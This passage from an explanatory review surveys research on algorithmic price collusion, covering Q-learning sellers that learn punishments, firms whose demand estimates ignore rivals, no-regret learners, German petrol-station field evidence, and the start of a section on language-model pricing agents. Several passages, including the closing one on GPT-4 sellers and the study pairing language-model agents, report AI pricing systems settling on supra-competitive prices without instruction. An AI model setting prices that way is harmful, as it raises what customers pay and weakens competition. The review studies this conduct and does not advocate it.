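A simple default may explain part of this. Against a rival that prices at random, the best price is 1.58 whatever happened last period, so that price has the highest value in the table early on. Later the sellers stop visiting most states, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that entries away from the usual prices keep their starting values or reflect only a few tries. Any unfamiliar price could then move a seller from 1.78 towards 1.58, even if the seller had learned no rule about undercutting. Researchers measured somewhat deeper drops, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

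In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) answer that genuine collusion can include punishing a price rise, as grim trigger does. They admit they find it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

### How prices stay high with no threat

A Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compare such a program with one that also works out what its other prices would have earned. In the toy market, a seller that prices high alongside its rival earns 6. The ordinary program records the 6 and learns nothing about the low price. The counterfactual program also records that a low price would have earned 9, and after a few such periods it cuts its price. In the paper's own simple market, counterfactual learning can lead to competitive prices,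 while learning only from the price charged can lead to prices near the monopoly level.

Counterfactual learning needs extra information about how customers would have reacted to a price the program did not charge, even if that information is only an estimate. So it isn't simply a better version of the same software, although a firm with a decent demand model could use it.

If a program learns only from the prices it charges, it matters when it stops experimenting. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin blame too little exploration for what they call "seemingly collusive" outcomes. In Friedrich and colleagues' summary of the argument, the programs lock in on high prices early as a result.

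Suppose that in the toy market a program without memory stops exploring when its entry for the high price is 6 and its entry for the low price is 4.5. The 4.5 comes from periods when the rival was also pricing low. The program will price high from then on. At a learning rate of 0.15, three more tries at undercutting a high-priced rival would have raised the low-price entry to about 6.2, and the program would have chosen the low price instead.

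*Learning to Charge More* (2025) puts a lower bound on the probability that Q-learning firms with limited experimentation end up at high prices. These firms can learn grim trigger, which is an equilibrium under the usual condition on the discount factor, or "naive collusion", which generally isn't an equilibrium. Firms that stop experimenting early can therefore end up at high prices with or without a working threat to punish price cuts.

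Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a way that programs can come to collude even if they never stop exploring. They call it spontaneous coupling, and the toy market meets their conditions. In this version, each program has one table entry for the high price and one for the low price, and no memory, so neither can threaten the other. Each counts only current profit and explores in 10% of periods by choosing either price at random, so it charges the price with the smaller entry in its table in 5% of periods. The two tables start out identical, as the proof assumes.

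1. Both programs prefer the high price, which earns 5.75 on average because the rival occasionally undercuts. A rare experimental price cut earns 8.75 on average, so the entry for the low price creeps up.
2. The entry for the low price overtakes the entry for the high price, and both programs switch to pricing low.
3. With both pricing low, the low price earns only about 4.25. The programs update that entry in nearly every period, so it falls quickly. A lone high price would now earn just 1.25 on average, but the programs try it in only 5% of periods, so its entry stays close to its old value.
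4. The entry for the low price drops below the entry for the high price. Both programs go back to pricing high, and the cycle starts again.

In the toy market, the equations predict that the programs rate the high price above the low one about 90% of the time. Each program keeps comparing a recent estimate of the low price's value with an old estimate of the high price's value, made when its rival was also pricing high.

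More exploration breaks the cycle. For a market shaped like this one, the cut-off is

1 − √(gain from undercutting / loss from being undercut) = 1 − √(3/5) ≈ 0.23.

If the programs explore in more than about 23% of periods, they end up pricing low. Below that, some starting entries lead to the cycle and others to low prices. The cycle also disappears if the programs update both entries at the same speed, which fits what Asker and colleagues found about counterfactual learning.

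The proof treats learning as a smooth process of very small steps. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion: Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall* (2024) reports that the theory fits simulations less well when the settings differ from the original ones. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* lists the factors that earlier work had identified: little exploration, updating only the chosen action, and sellers that often make the same choice.

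### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues accept that programs can get stuck. They call high prices "genuine" collusion when a threat supports them and "spurious" when the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. In a 2023 paper, they study what produces each kind in a market where two sellers offer identical products that cost 1 to make and customers pay up to 2.

Calvano and colleagues blame the high prices on the way the programs explore. In the studies by Asker and colleagues, every entry in a program's Q-table starts far too high, which drives the exploration. In the 2020 experiment, programs explored at random and began with neutral entries. Calvano and colleagues ran both versions 1,000 times, using programs without memory. With high starting entries, prices settled well above cost. With random exploration, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest price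 on the list that was above cost.

When the researchers gave the programs memory but made them care almost entirely about current profit, high starting entries in the Q-table still led to high prices, although no threat could work on such impatient sellers. Programs that explored at random priced competitively. As the researchers made those programs more patient, prices rose until the sellers earned more than 80% of monopoly profit, and forced price cuts then set off punishments.

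This is good evidence that random exploration does not produce high prices by itself. It is a better answer to Asker and colleagues than to den Boer and colleagues, whose two-price sellers also explored at random. Those sellers had both memory and patience, yet more than half of the pairs failed to reach an equilibrium. High prices may require patience even if some patient pairs never learned a threat that works.

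High starting entries in the Q-table don't always mean that the sellers are stuck. In one version of the 2020 experiment, sellers with high starting entries also had memory and patience, and 95% of forced price cuts were still unprofitable.

### Meeting a stranger

Two sellers trained together may each have learned a way of colluding, or only how to deal with one partner. Researchers can test this by swapping partners. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain fell to about 0.20 after a swap, then recovered as the programs kept learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the same swap with learning switched off, in 2,000 random matchings. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average was 0.669 for original partners and 0.134 for new ones. Even when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price, the average was only 0.138.

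Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) re-paired sellers from 12 trained pairs for about 100 periods, and most of the new pairs earned less than they would have at the competitive price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) matched a trained Q-learning seller with a language-model agent, which sets prices based on instructions given in words. Two patient language-model agents took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting high prices. The mixed pair never reached them, whether or not the Q-learning seller kept learning. The language-model agent tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learning seller did not respond.

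One exception is work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, as described by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. When each program could use only its own last price to set the next one, high prices survived a change of setting. But a program without access to its rival's price cannot detect undercutting, so a threat to punish undercutting probably did not keep prices high in the new setting.

The original partners may have had a threat even though collusion collapsed after a swap. In the two-price market, sellers that had learned win-stay, lose-shift could change partners and keep colluding, because they would all be using the same rule. With 15 prices there are many ways to punish and forgive, so two sellers can each have learned one that worked with their old partner and still fail to collude with each other. The swaps do show that a firm can't buy a trained Q-learning seller and expect it to collude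 with whatever rival it meets, because the seller would have to learn again while setting real prices.

### Telling a threat from a trap

A better test than trying a single price cut is to look for the most profitable way to exploit the rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this by freezing one seller's rule and calculating the best pricing plan against it. In 92% of their pairs, a one-period cut lost money, much as in 2020. But the best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both sellers were already playing their best reply in only one of 1,024 pairs. Most of these punishments stop a seller that cuts its price once and then goes back to its old rule, but not one that plans ahead.

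This is the strongest evidence that the sellers were partly stuck, but it conflicts with the 2020 finding that both sellers were playing best replies in about half the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one price change at a time. Training may also matter, since they stopped after 2 million periods and reset the market every 10,000. When they instead trained pairs to the original standard, the best plan's gain was smaller but still substantial at 10.4%, though they tested only five pairs.

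Their argument from how prices recover is less useful. In 914 of their pairs, prices return to the same resting point from every possible state, so they would recover after any disturbance. But two sellers using win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price market also return to high prices from every state, and their threat to punish a price cut is real. A response that depends on the size of the cut is harder to explain as drift. Frick shows one run in which prices recovered after small cuts but fell to near the competitive level, and stayed there, after large ones.

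Changing how the programs learn would also help to separate the explanations. Counterfactual learning should lower prices if sellers are stuck because they never find out what undercutting would earn, but prices should stay high if the threat of retaliation is what deters undercutting. Calvano and colleagues note that, in work by Asker and colleagues, genuine collusion still emerged under counterfactual learning when the market allowed it, even though the programs were set up to assume competitive rivals.

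Neural networks that set continuous prices have no table of 225 states from which to calculate the best plan. An investigator with saved versions of both programs could instead freeze one and let the other keep exploring against it. If the exploring seller finds a way to earn more by undercutting, it had been stuck. If a long and varied search keeps leading back to the high price, the rival's threat is probably keeping it from undercutting. The training logs would help explain the result, because they can show whether the seller had ever tried undercutting after prices settled and how its rival responded.

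## Sellers that never threaten and still price high

A Q-learning seller can in principle learn to threaten its rival, because it remembers the rival's last price and takes future profit into account. Simpler pricing software does neither. It estimates from past sales how demand depends on price, then charges the price that looks most profitable today. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that competing firms using this method can end up at the monopoly price, even though none of their programs uses a rival's price.

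### Leaving out the rival's price

In one of their markets, two firms with no costs sell similar products, and firm 1's average sales are

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + ½p₂.

The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. Each firm fits a straight line, q = A − Bp, to its own past prices (p) and sales (q), treating anything the rival does as noise. It then charges A/(2B), the price that maximises p × q along that line.

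Suppose a firm has charged 0.60 half the time and 0.80 the other half, while its rival's price averaged 0.70. The line it fits depends on whether the two prices moved together:

| Rival's price when the firm charged 0.60 / 0.80 | Firm's sales | Estimated B | Price the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.750 / 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.675 |
| 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.725 / 0.575 | 0.75 | 0.783 |
| 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.700 / 0.600 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

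In the top row the firm estimates B correctly, and 0.675 is its true best reply to a rival at 0.70. In the bottom row the rival raised its price at the same times as the firm, which sent some customers back to the firm. The firm lost few sales when its price went up, so it concludes that customers don't care much about price, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

The bias arises only when the firms' prices move together. In this model the prices start out independent and random, but they become correlated once the firms act on their estimates. Suppose both firms spend ten periods charging random, uncorrelated prices around 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without random swings in demand, both then estimate B correctly and charge 0.625, the best reply to 0.50. Because both raised their prices at once, each firm's records now pair a higher price of its own with a higher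 price from its rival. Each firm then underestimates B and charges 0.71, which is already above the competitive price. Their next three prices are about 0.82, 0.90 and 0.94.

A firm can't detect the mistake from its own data. At a price of 1, the line in the bottom row predicts sales of 0.5, and the firm does sell 0.5. The line is wrong only about prices the firm no longer charges. If the firm cut its price to 0.75 while its rival stayed at 1, its profit would rise from 0.50 to 0.5625. The rival would barely react, because one unusual period hardly changes an estimate based on a long history. A forced-deviation test would therefore show that undercutting is profitable, so by the economists' definition these firms are not colluding.

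### When it happens

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that firms pricing this way could settle on prices below, at or above the competitive price, depending on their starting data. They proved this by constructing starting data that produced each outcome. Baek and colleagues ask which outcome follows from ordinary starting data.

Their main theorem covers any number of identical firms whose demand is linear and depends more on their own price than on their rivals' prices. The firms explore independently for a very long time, then run for a very long time without exploring. Prices end up above the competitive level if every firm's average starting price is above its best reply to the others' average, or if every firm's is below it. In either case, all the firms first move in the same direction, and the proof shows that they keep doing so. With two firms, at least a quarter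 of the possible pairs of starting averages meet one of these conditions. If one firm's average starts at 0.50 and the other's at 0.90, they first move in opposite directions, and the theorem doesn't apply.

How high prices go depends on where they start. When both firms start at the same average price and explore very little, an average between the competitive and monopoly prices persists. An average below the competitive price climbs to the monopoly price, so low introductory prices can lead to monopoly prices.

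Chance also affects where prices end up. In 2,500 simulated runs of the same code in the same market, both firms started around 0.66, just under the competitive price. About a quarter of the runs stayed near that price, and the rest moved close to the monopoly price.

Baek and colleagues also simulated the Boston rental market, with 801 representative apartments and 920 representative households. They treated each apartment as a separate firm and used a more realistic demand formula. When rents started about 20% above or below the competitive level, they were above that level within five periods of estimating and repricing. Rents ended closest to the competitive level when they started at it. The simulation is evidence that the effect also occurs outside the simple model. It doesn't show whether Boston's actual rents are too high, because the researchers chose the apartments' costs so that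 the observed rents would count as competitive.

### Would a firm keep ignoring its rival?

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study nearly the same software but are much less worried. They call a seller oblivious if it leaves rivals' prices out of its demand estimate, and informed if it includes them. The main difference from Baek and colleagues' model is that Wu and Zeevi's sellers keep adding random changes to their prices.

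If those changes stay large enough, they outweigh the correlation, and oblivious sellers converge on the competitive price. The proof requires a lot of exploration relative to the effect of rivals' prices, but in simulations prices converged even when this condition failed by a factor of ten or more. If exploration fades, prices can settle at many different levels. In one set of simulations, most pairs with identical exploration schedules ended up above the competitive price. When one seller explored much more than the other, the results clustered around the competitive price.

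The seller that explores more also has an advantage, because its estimate becomes nearly correct and it can choose a true best reply. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to explore more than its rival, until all of them explore permanently and prices fall. But permanent exploration reduces revenue, and an informed seller can avoid most of that loss. Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers should include rivals' prices in their estimates, and that high prices among oblivious sellers are "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

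The two papers agree on the cause but disagree about whether firms keep experimenting. Wu and Zeevi's argument is persuasive for a firm that knows it is missing something. But a firm at the monopoly price in the earlier example may see no reason to experiment, because its line predicts its sales correctly. Wu and Zeevi's comparison also assumes that oblivious sellers never stop exploring. In the example, two oblivious sellers that have stopped exploring earn 0.50 each, compared with 0.44 at the competitive price. Either could earn more for a while by taking its rival's price into account, but both benefit as long as neither does.

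### Two kinds of regret

A firm that compared its profits with what other prices would have earned would discover the mistake. Computer scientists build learning programs around this comparison. Let u(p, r) be a seller's profit when it charges p and its rival charges r. After T periods, in which the seller charged p₁, p₂, … and the rival r₁, r₂, …, the seller's external regret is

max over p of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ).

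This is the regret that Exp3 limits, measured against the best single price. Swap regret allows more detailed second thoughts:

max over π of Σ u(π(pₜ), rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ),

where π is any rule of the form "whenever I charged 10, charge 8 instead". A program has "no regret" of either kind if its regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. Both kinds take the rival's prices as given, so neither accounts for how the rival would have reacted. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains, developers can convert any program with no external regret into one with no swap regret.

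*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that two sellers with no external regret can sustain prices as high as you like. The market has two identical sellers with no costs, and customers who buy from one of them whatever the price. The competitive price is 2, and the monopoly price has no upper limit.

In a numerical version of their construction, both sellers charge 10 in ten periods out of eleven and 100 in the eleventh. They split total sales of one unit each period, so each earns 10 × 5 + 50 = 100 over the eleven periods. The best single price, about 95.5, would earn a seller only about 94, because it wins almost every customer when the rival charges 100 but almost none in the other ten periods. So neither seller has any external regret, although the lower of their two prices is five times the competitive price. Both have a lot of swap regret,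 because a seller that had charged 8 whenever it charged 10 would have earned about 7 in each of those periods instead of 5.

The theorem shows that such sellers exist, but not that ordinary software will behave like them. The two sellers must switch to 100 in the same periods. The simplest way to arrange that is to give both programs the same timetable, along with an ordinary learning rule to fall back on if the other seller departs from it. Writing that code would be close to writing a cartel agreement. When Nisan and Zerah ran two standard programs with no external regret in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 market, prices fell to the competitive level.

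### High prices that neither seller wants to leave

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which prices are high but no seller seems to be making a threat or a mistake. Economists usually assume that a high price requires one or the other.

In the simplest market, two sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. The competitive price is close to 0. Suppose seller B picks its price uniformly at random each period, regardless of seller A's price. If A charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. A no-regret learning program will therefore learn to charge about 0.5. B then wins whenever its random price is below 0.5. On average, A earns 0.25 per period, B earns 0.125, and customers pay 0.375.

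B can do better by choosing high prices more often. With the best probabilities, each seller earns about 0.37 and customers pay about 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. These figures come from calculations for up to 200 possible prices, but the general proof guarantees B only about 1% of monopoly revenue. The proof assumes that there are two sellers, that total demand is fixed, that A has no external regret, and that B earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random. A similar result holds when the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, as long as customers are sensitive enough to price.

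If A also has no swap regret and B uses the best probabilities, then, unlike the oblivious firms, neither seller can gain appreciably by switching to any other program. B never reacts to anything, so it cannot punish A. B avoids undercutting more often because A would learn to charge less, but A would only be adjusting to the market as any competitor would. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to change to include such cases.

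Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, disagrees. He says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that "collusion is a two-way thing" and that there must be something a single seller can do to avoid it. He proposes that the seller have no swap regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers meet that standard, and that B fails it. B would have earned more by undercutting A's actual prices. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the no-threats theorem, replies that a seller can have regret by being "kind of dumb", and that this has never been illegal.

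The result also depends on having few sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the N sellers' programs are best replies to one another. If one seller with no more than the median profit switches to a no-regret program, the average price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of the monopoly price. This limit is 85% of the monopoly price with two sellers and 33% with ten. It no longer holds if the other programs can adapt to the switch.

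### Programs that drop losing prices

Nisan and Zerah also identify a large family of programs that cannot keep prices high against one another. They call a program domination-avoiding if it eventually almost never charges a price when another would have earned more in nearly every period so far. This is a weak requirement. In the toy market with two prices, the low price earns more than the high price whatever the rival does, so two domination-avoiding programs must end up pricing low.

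With more prices, the argument works in stages. Some of the highest prices earn less than a lower price whatever the rival charges, so both programs stop using them. Once those are gone, the next-highest prices earn less than a lower price against any price the rival still uses, so the programs drop them too. The programs also eliminate the lowest prices in this way, working upward. In a market with two identical sellers, logit demand and a finite list of prices, only prices within two steps of the competitive price remain, where a step is the largest gap between neighbouring prices.

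The family includes most standard no-regret programs and every program with no swap regret, even if they remember past prices. Q-learning is not in the family, because a Q-learning program can accept a lower profit now to get a higher one later. Nisan and Zerah compare this to the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists eating one marshmallow gets a second.

Oblivious firms fall outside the family for a different reason. In Baek and colleagues' market, a price of 0.75 earns more than a price of 1 whatever the rival charges, yet the firms can stay close to 1. They use an incorrect line to estimate what 0.75 would earn, and never calculate what it would have earned in past periods.

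The guarantee holds only if both sellers are domination-avoiding, since seller A can be domination-avoiding and still face a rival like B. It also applies only in the very long run. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a related result for a narrower group of programs, and with 20 possible prices their bound on the waiting time exceeds 10⁷⁸ periods. In Nisan and Zerah's simulations, a million periods were enough.

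### Where intent could still be found

An investigator can search a trained Q-learning program's table for low values after a price cut, but the programs in this section contain nothing similar. An oblivious firm's program has two estimates calculated from its own sales. Seller A's program can work with a score for each price, and seller B's needs only a fixed list of probabilities. None of these programs represents how a rival would respond to a price cut, so an expectation of retaliation cannot explain their high prices. They therefore contain no strategy towards a rival that a court could interpret as intent.

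The people who chose the program may still have intended to keep prices high. Wu and Zeevi note that opaque software gives sellers "plausible deniability", and that published research has suggested ignoring rivals might be profitable. A developer could have innocent reasons for leaving out rivals' prices, such as the cost of collecting them. That explanation is hard to believe if the developer had the data, found that using it improved sales predictions and led to lower recommended prices, and still kept the version that ignored it. That would be evidence that the firm wanted high prices, though not that it had agreed on them with anyone.

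Seller B's code could reveal even less about intent. One firm might choose those probabilities because it worked out that they would teach its rival's program to charge more. Another might try a few lists of probabilities and end up with the same one because it was the most profitable. The two firms would be running identical software, even though only the first set out to raise its rival's price.

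## German petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Researchers studying real markets usually have only prices, without the code, settings and full record of attempted prices that a simulation provides. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, were the first to study what happened when competing firms in a real market adopted pricing software on a large scale. They looked at German petrol stations, for which AI pricing software became widely available in 2017, according to trade publications. They found that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it.

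German stations must report each price change to a government office within a minute, and websites and apps then publish it. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets pricing software track every price change a rival makes. The researchers had these prices for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, but no list of the stations that used the software.

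### Inferring who had adopted

The researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method in a summary of the study. It uses four markers: how often prices change each day, how quickly they respond to rivals' price changes, how strongly they respond to crude oil costs, and how strongly they respond to local weather. For each marker, the researchers tested each week as a possible break point and kept the one with the strongest evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if its break points for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

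A working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives more detail, although it uses three markers and somewhat different estimates. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from an average of six changes a day to nine. Stations with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54, which is a modest gain given that sellers advertised the software as reacting "rapidly, continuously and intelligently".

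Some of these stations were probably classed as adopters by coincidence. Two dates picked at random from three years fall within four weeks of each other about 6% of the time, and four markers give six pairs of dates that could match by chance. The clustering in mid-2017 is the best evidence that the method picked up real adoption. Random misclassification would tend to hide an effect of the software rather than create one.

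### Why the brand matters

Adopters differed from other stations before they adopted the software. They were in denser areas and faced more competition, and they may have had better managers. A station might have bought the software because its margins were falling. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would confuse these differences with the effect of the software.

The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection to the station's margins. Most German stations belong to a brand such as Aral or Shell, and a brand's head office can train staff and pay part of the cost of new technology. Its decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. Since the researchers couldn't observe head-office decisions, they used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software.

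If that share rises by 20 percentage points more at one brand than at another, a station of the first brand becomes about 13 points more likely to adopt, by the working paper's estimates. If margins at the first brand's stations also rise by 0.1 cents a litre more, the implied effect of adopting is 0.1 / 0.13, or about 0.8 cents a litre.

The division turns a small difference between brands into a much larger estimate, so the method depends heavily on head offices having changed nothing else. A new pricing policy introduced with the software could produce the whole effect if it added 0.1 cents to margins. This is a real concern because the working paper found almost no effect on margins in a comparison without the instrument.

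Assad and colleagues used local broadband quality as a second instrument, since the software needs a good connection. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger, which is reassuring about the average effect. But two stations in one postcode have much the same internet service, so they couldn't use broadband to study pairs of competing stations. The study's most important result, which concerns those pairs, therefore depends on the brand instrument alone.

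### Margins rose when every station adopted

In the published version, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, compared with similar markets where none did. Earlier drafts gave lower figures, some of which are still cited. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) quotes 28% for duopolies and 9% for all stations with competitors, from a 2020 draft.

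In the working paper, when both stations in a duopoly adopted pricing software, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre from a base of about 8.4, and the pump price rose by 4 cents, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 duopolies. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in margins runs from roughly 10% to 66%, so the finding that margins rose is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

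When only one of the two stations adopted the software, the researchers found no significant change in average margins or in the other station's margins.

The result for monopoly stations is uncertain. The working paper estimated an effect of 0.3 cents for stations alone in their postcode and 0.9 cents for stations with competitors, but the interval around the monopoly estimate runs from about −0.7 to 1.3 cents, which includes 0.9. "Monopoly" is also a loose description, since more than half of these stations must have had a rival within five kilometres, just across a postcode boundary. If the software softens competition, counting these stations as monopolies would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

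### A slow rise

In the working paper, Assad and colleagues also tracked duopolies over time. They measured how often a station responded to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price within five minutes.

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre (95% interval) | Change in chance of answering a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | +6 points |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.4) | +8 points |
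| More than a year | 3.9 (0.4 to 7.4) | +23 points |

They describe margins as rising after a delay of about a year. The estimates look more like a gradual rise that becomes clear only after a year, and Frick also describes the published result as a gradual increase.

The working paper compares the delay with the slow learning of the Q-learning sellers in the 2020 experiment. That comparison works only if a simulated period lasts a few minutes. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes in a year, while the simulated sellers needed on the order of a million periods to settle. If the German programs learned to collude in a year, they used a much faster method or did most of their learning beforehand. Vendors say that their programs train on past data before they set prices.

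People also take time to coordinate. The working paper cites research showing that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices. A station manager who repeatedly sees a rival match every price cut may stop undercutting, even if no program has learned to threaten retaliation. The slow rise at the stations is therefore evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether people or programs were learning.

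### Testing other explanations

*Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) objects that field studies of this kind can't distinguish collusion from better ordinary pricing. A station might have started forecasting demand more accurately when it installed a program that learns.

The duopoly results are the best answer to this objection. Stations that adopted alone gained nothing measurable, and pairs that both adopted gained most after a year. A better forecast should help a station fairly soon, whatever software its rival uses. Better forecasting may still have helped in smaller ways. Monopoly stations lowered their highest prices by 1.2 cents after adopting, perhaps because the software stopped them from overcharging by mistake.

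The possibility that the programs never learned to compete is harder to rule out. The researchers argue that such programs would have started with high margins, which might then have fallen. But in the model by Baek and colleagues, sellers that ignore each other's prices can start below the competitive price and climb to the monopoly price, provided that their prices move together. That too would raise margins gradually, and only where both stations had adopted the software.

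How stations responded to price cuts helps to separate the two. Sellers that ignore rivals wouldn't react to an undercut within minutes. In the working paper, adoption by both stations raised the chance of answering a price cut by 18 percentage points, while the chance of answering a price *rise* didn't increase. The usually dearer station also stopped undercutting the cheaper one, which it had done on about 10% of days in markets without adopters. (The estimated fall is 13 points, more than the whole of the original 10%, so it is too imprecise to take literally.)

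Part of this evidence is circular, because the researchers used speed of response to rivals as one of the markers to identify adopters. That doesn't explain why adopters became quicker to follow cuts but not rises, or why the difference grew over time. The margin results also held when the researchers identified adopters only by how often and by how much they changed prices.

Even so, matching a price cut is weaker evidence than the punishments in the simulations. There, the rival went below the undercutter's price, and the researchers could calculate that the cut had lost money. A competitive station may match a cut just to keep its customers. Clark and Ershov call the behaviour only "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price matching. Shell already promised to match nearby prices for its loyalty-card holders, but leaving out markets with Shell stations did not change the main findings.

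### Unknown software, perhaps from one supplier

Nobody outside the companies knows which programs the stations used. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since the summer, but a2i Systems told the researchers that it had never been active there.

In a published description of a2i's method, the program collects data, including competitors' prices, then uses a neural network to predict outcomes and set prices accordingly. The description doesn't mention exploration. Assad and colleagues think this sounds closer to a program that adapts passively to rivals' past behavior. Such a program cannot reach a collusive equilibrium if it only looks for the best current price. So the design that outsiders know most about does not fit well with the theory that the programs learned to collude, and it may never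 have run in Germany.

If both stations in a market bought from the same supplier, its program could have used information from both or set both prices. Online advertising provides a precedent. Decarolis and Rovigatti found in 2019 that advertisers who bid through a common intermediary paid less, at the platform's expense. The German results held for pairs of stations from different brands, so a single head office was probably not setting both prices. But different brands can use the same supplier, and the price data don't rule that out. The slow rise is weak evidence against a supplier having coordinated prices from the start. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of the software that stations use, which would show directly whether they shared a supplier.

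It is also unclear how much station managers interfered with the software's pricing. One vendor said that 80–90% of station owners leave its program's default operation unchanged. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could choose whether to use a pricing program. It found only limited evidence that the program encouraged collusion, partly because people kept overriding it and undercutting its prices. If German managers did the same, the software's prices may have been higher than the ones drivers saw.

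### Online sellers

Researchers have found similar patterns online. In 2016, Chen and colleagues identified Amazon sellers that used pricing software by checking how closely their prices followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. Musolff later documented repricing patterns on Amazon. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes these patterns as consistent with tacit collusion. They don't prove collusion, because very simple rules can also produce strange prices. In 2011, two Amazon bots that kept reacting to each other priced a biology textbook at $24 million.

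Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that faster software can raise prices without collusion. Some of the online retailers they studied could change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. The two-firm market from the previous section, where q₁ = 1 − p₁ + ½p₂ and costs are zero, shows why this matters. Suppose firm 1 sets its price for the week and firm 2 can reply at once. Firm 2's most profitable reply is ½ + ¼p₁. Firm 1 can anticipate this, so it expects to sell

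1 − p₁ + ½(½ + ¼p₁) = 1.25 − 0.875p₁,

and it earns most by charging about 0.714. Firm 2 then charges 0.679. Both prices are above the competitive price of 0.667, and both firms earn more than they would under competition (0.446 and 0.460, against 0.444). Firm 2 isn't punishing anyone. It undercuts because that pays immediately, and firm 1 prices high because it knows it will be undercut anyway.

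Assad and colleagues looked for this effect in Germany. It should have raised margins when only one station adopted the software, but margins didn't rise. The test is weaker than it looks, because a cut in response time from 64 minutes to 54 would hardly have given a station a decisive speed advantage. It also doesn't rule out that prices rise without collusion when *both* sellers use programs that react to each other, since in Brown and MacKay's account such a program lets a firm commit to a response in advance.

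### Looking for intent in prices

The German results make it likely that competition weakened when neighbouring stations both adopted the software, but they don't show who, if anyone, intended this. If both stations in a village match every price cut within five minutes and margins rise, a developer may have written the matching rule to discourage undercutting, each program may have learned to match because matching was profitable, or a shared supplier may have set both prices. The price records could be identical in all three cases, but the first suggests purpose, the second perhaps only negligence, and the third a possible hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner.

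Clark and Ershov state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in the study. Some of the advertising is suggestive, though. Kantify, a Belgian supplier, listed avoiding price wars among the benefits of its software. An owner who bought a program for that reason wanted softer competition, but buying it did not amount to an agreement with a rival station. There is also no evidence that any German owner bought Kantify's product.

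The timing could matter more. A brand that saw margins rise only where its neighbours also had the software, and then extended it to more such places, would struggle to claim that it had no idea what the software was doing. Public price data can't show what a brand noticed, but an investigator could use them to choose where to start. In the working paper's data, that means about a hundred postcodes with two adopting stations each. For those stations, the investigator could request the supply contracts, the programs' settings from 2017 and the margin reports that head office read afterwards.

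## Language models that set prices

A petrol brand no longer needs specialised software to automate its pricing. It can give its sales figures to a large language model, ask in plain English for the most profitable price, and charge the price the model suggests. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested what happens when two competing sellers both do this. Nobody told the models to collude, but within 300 periods prices were well above the competitive level.

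That result is from the winter of 2023–24 and concerns GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Researchers have since tested newer models, markets that mix models from different companies, and agents that can write to each other.

### A small change of wording

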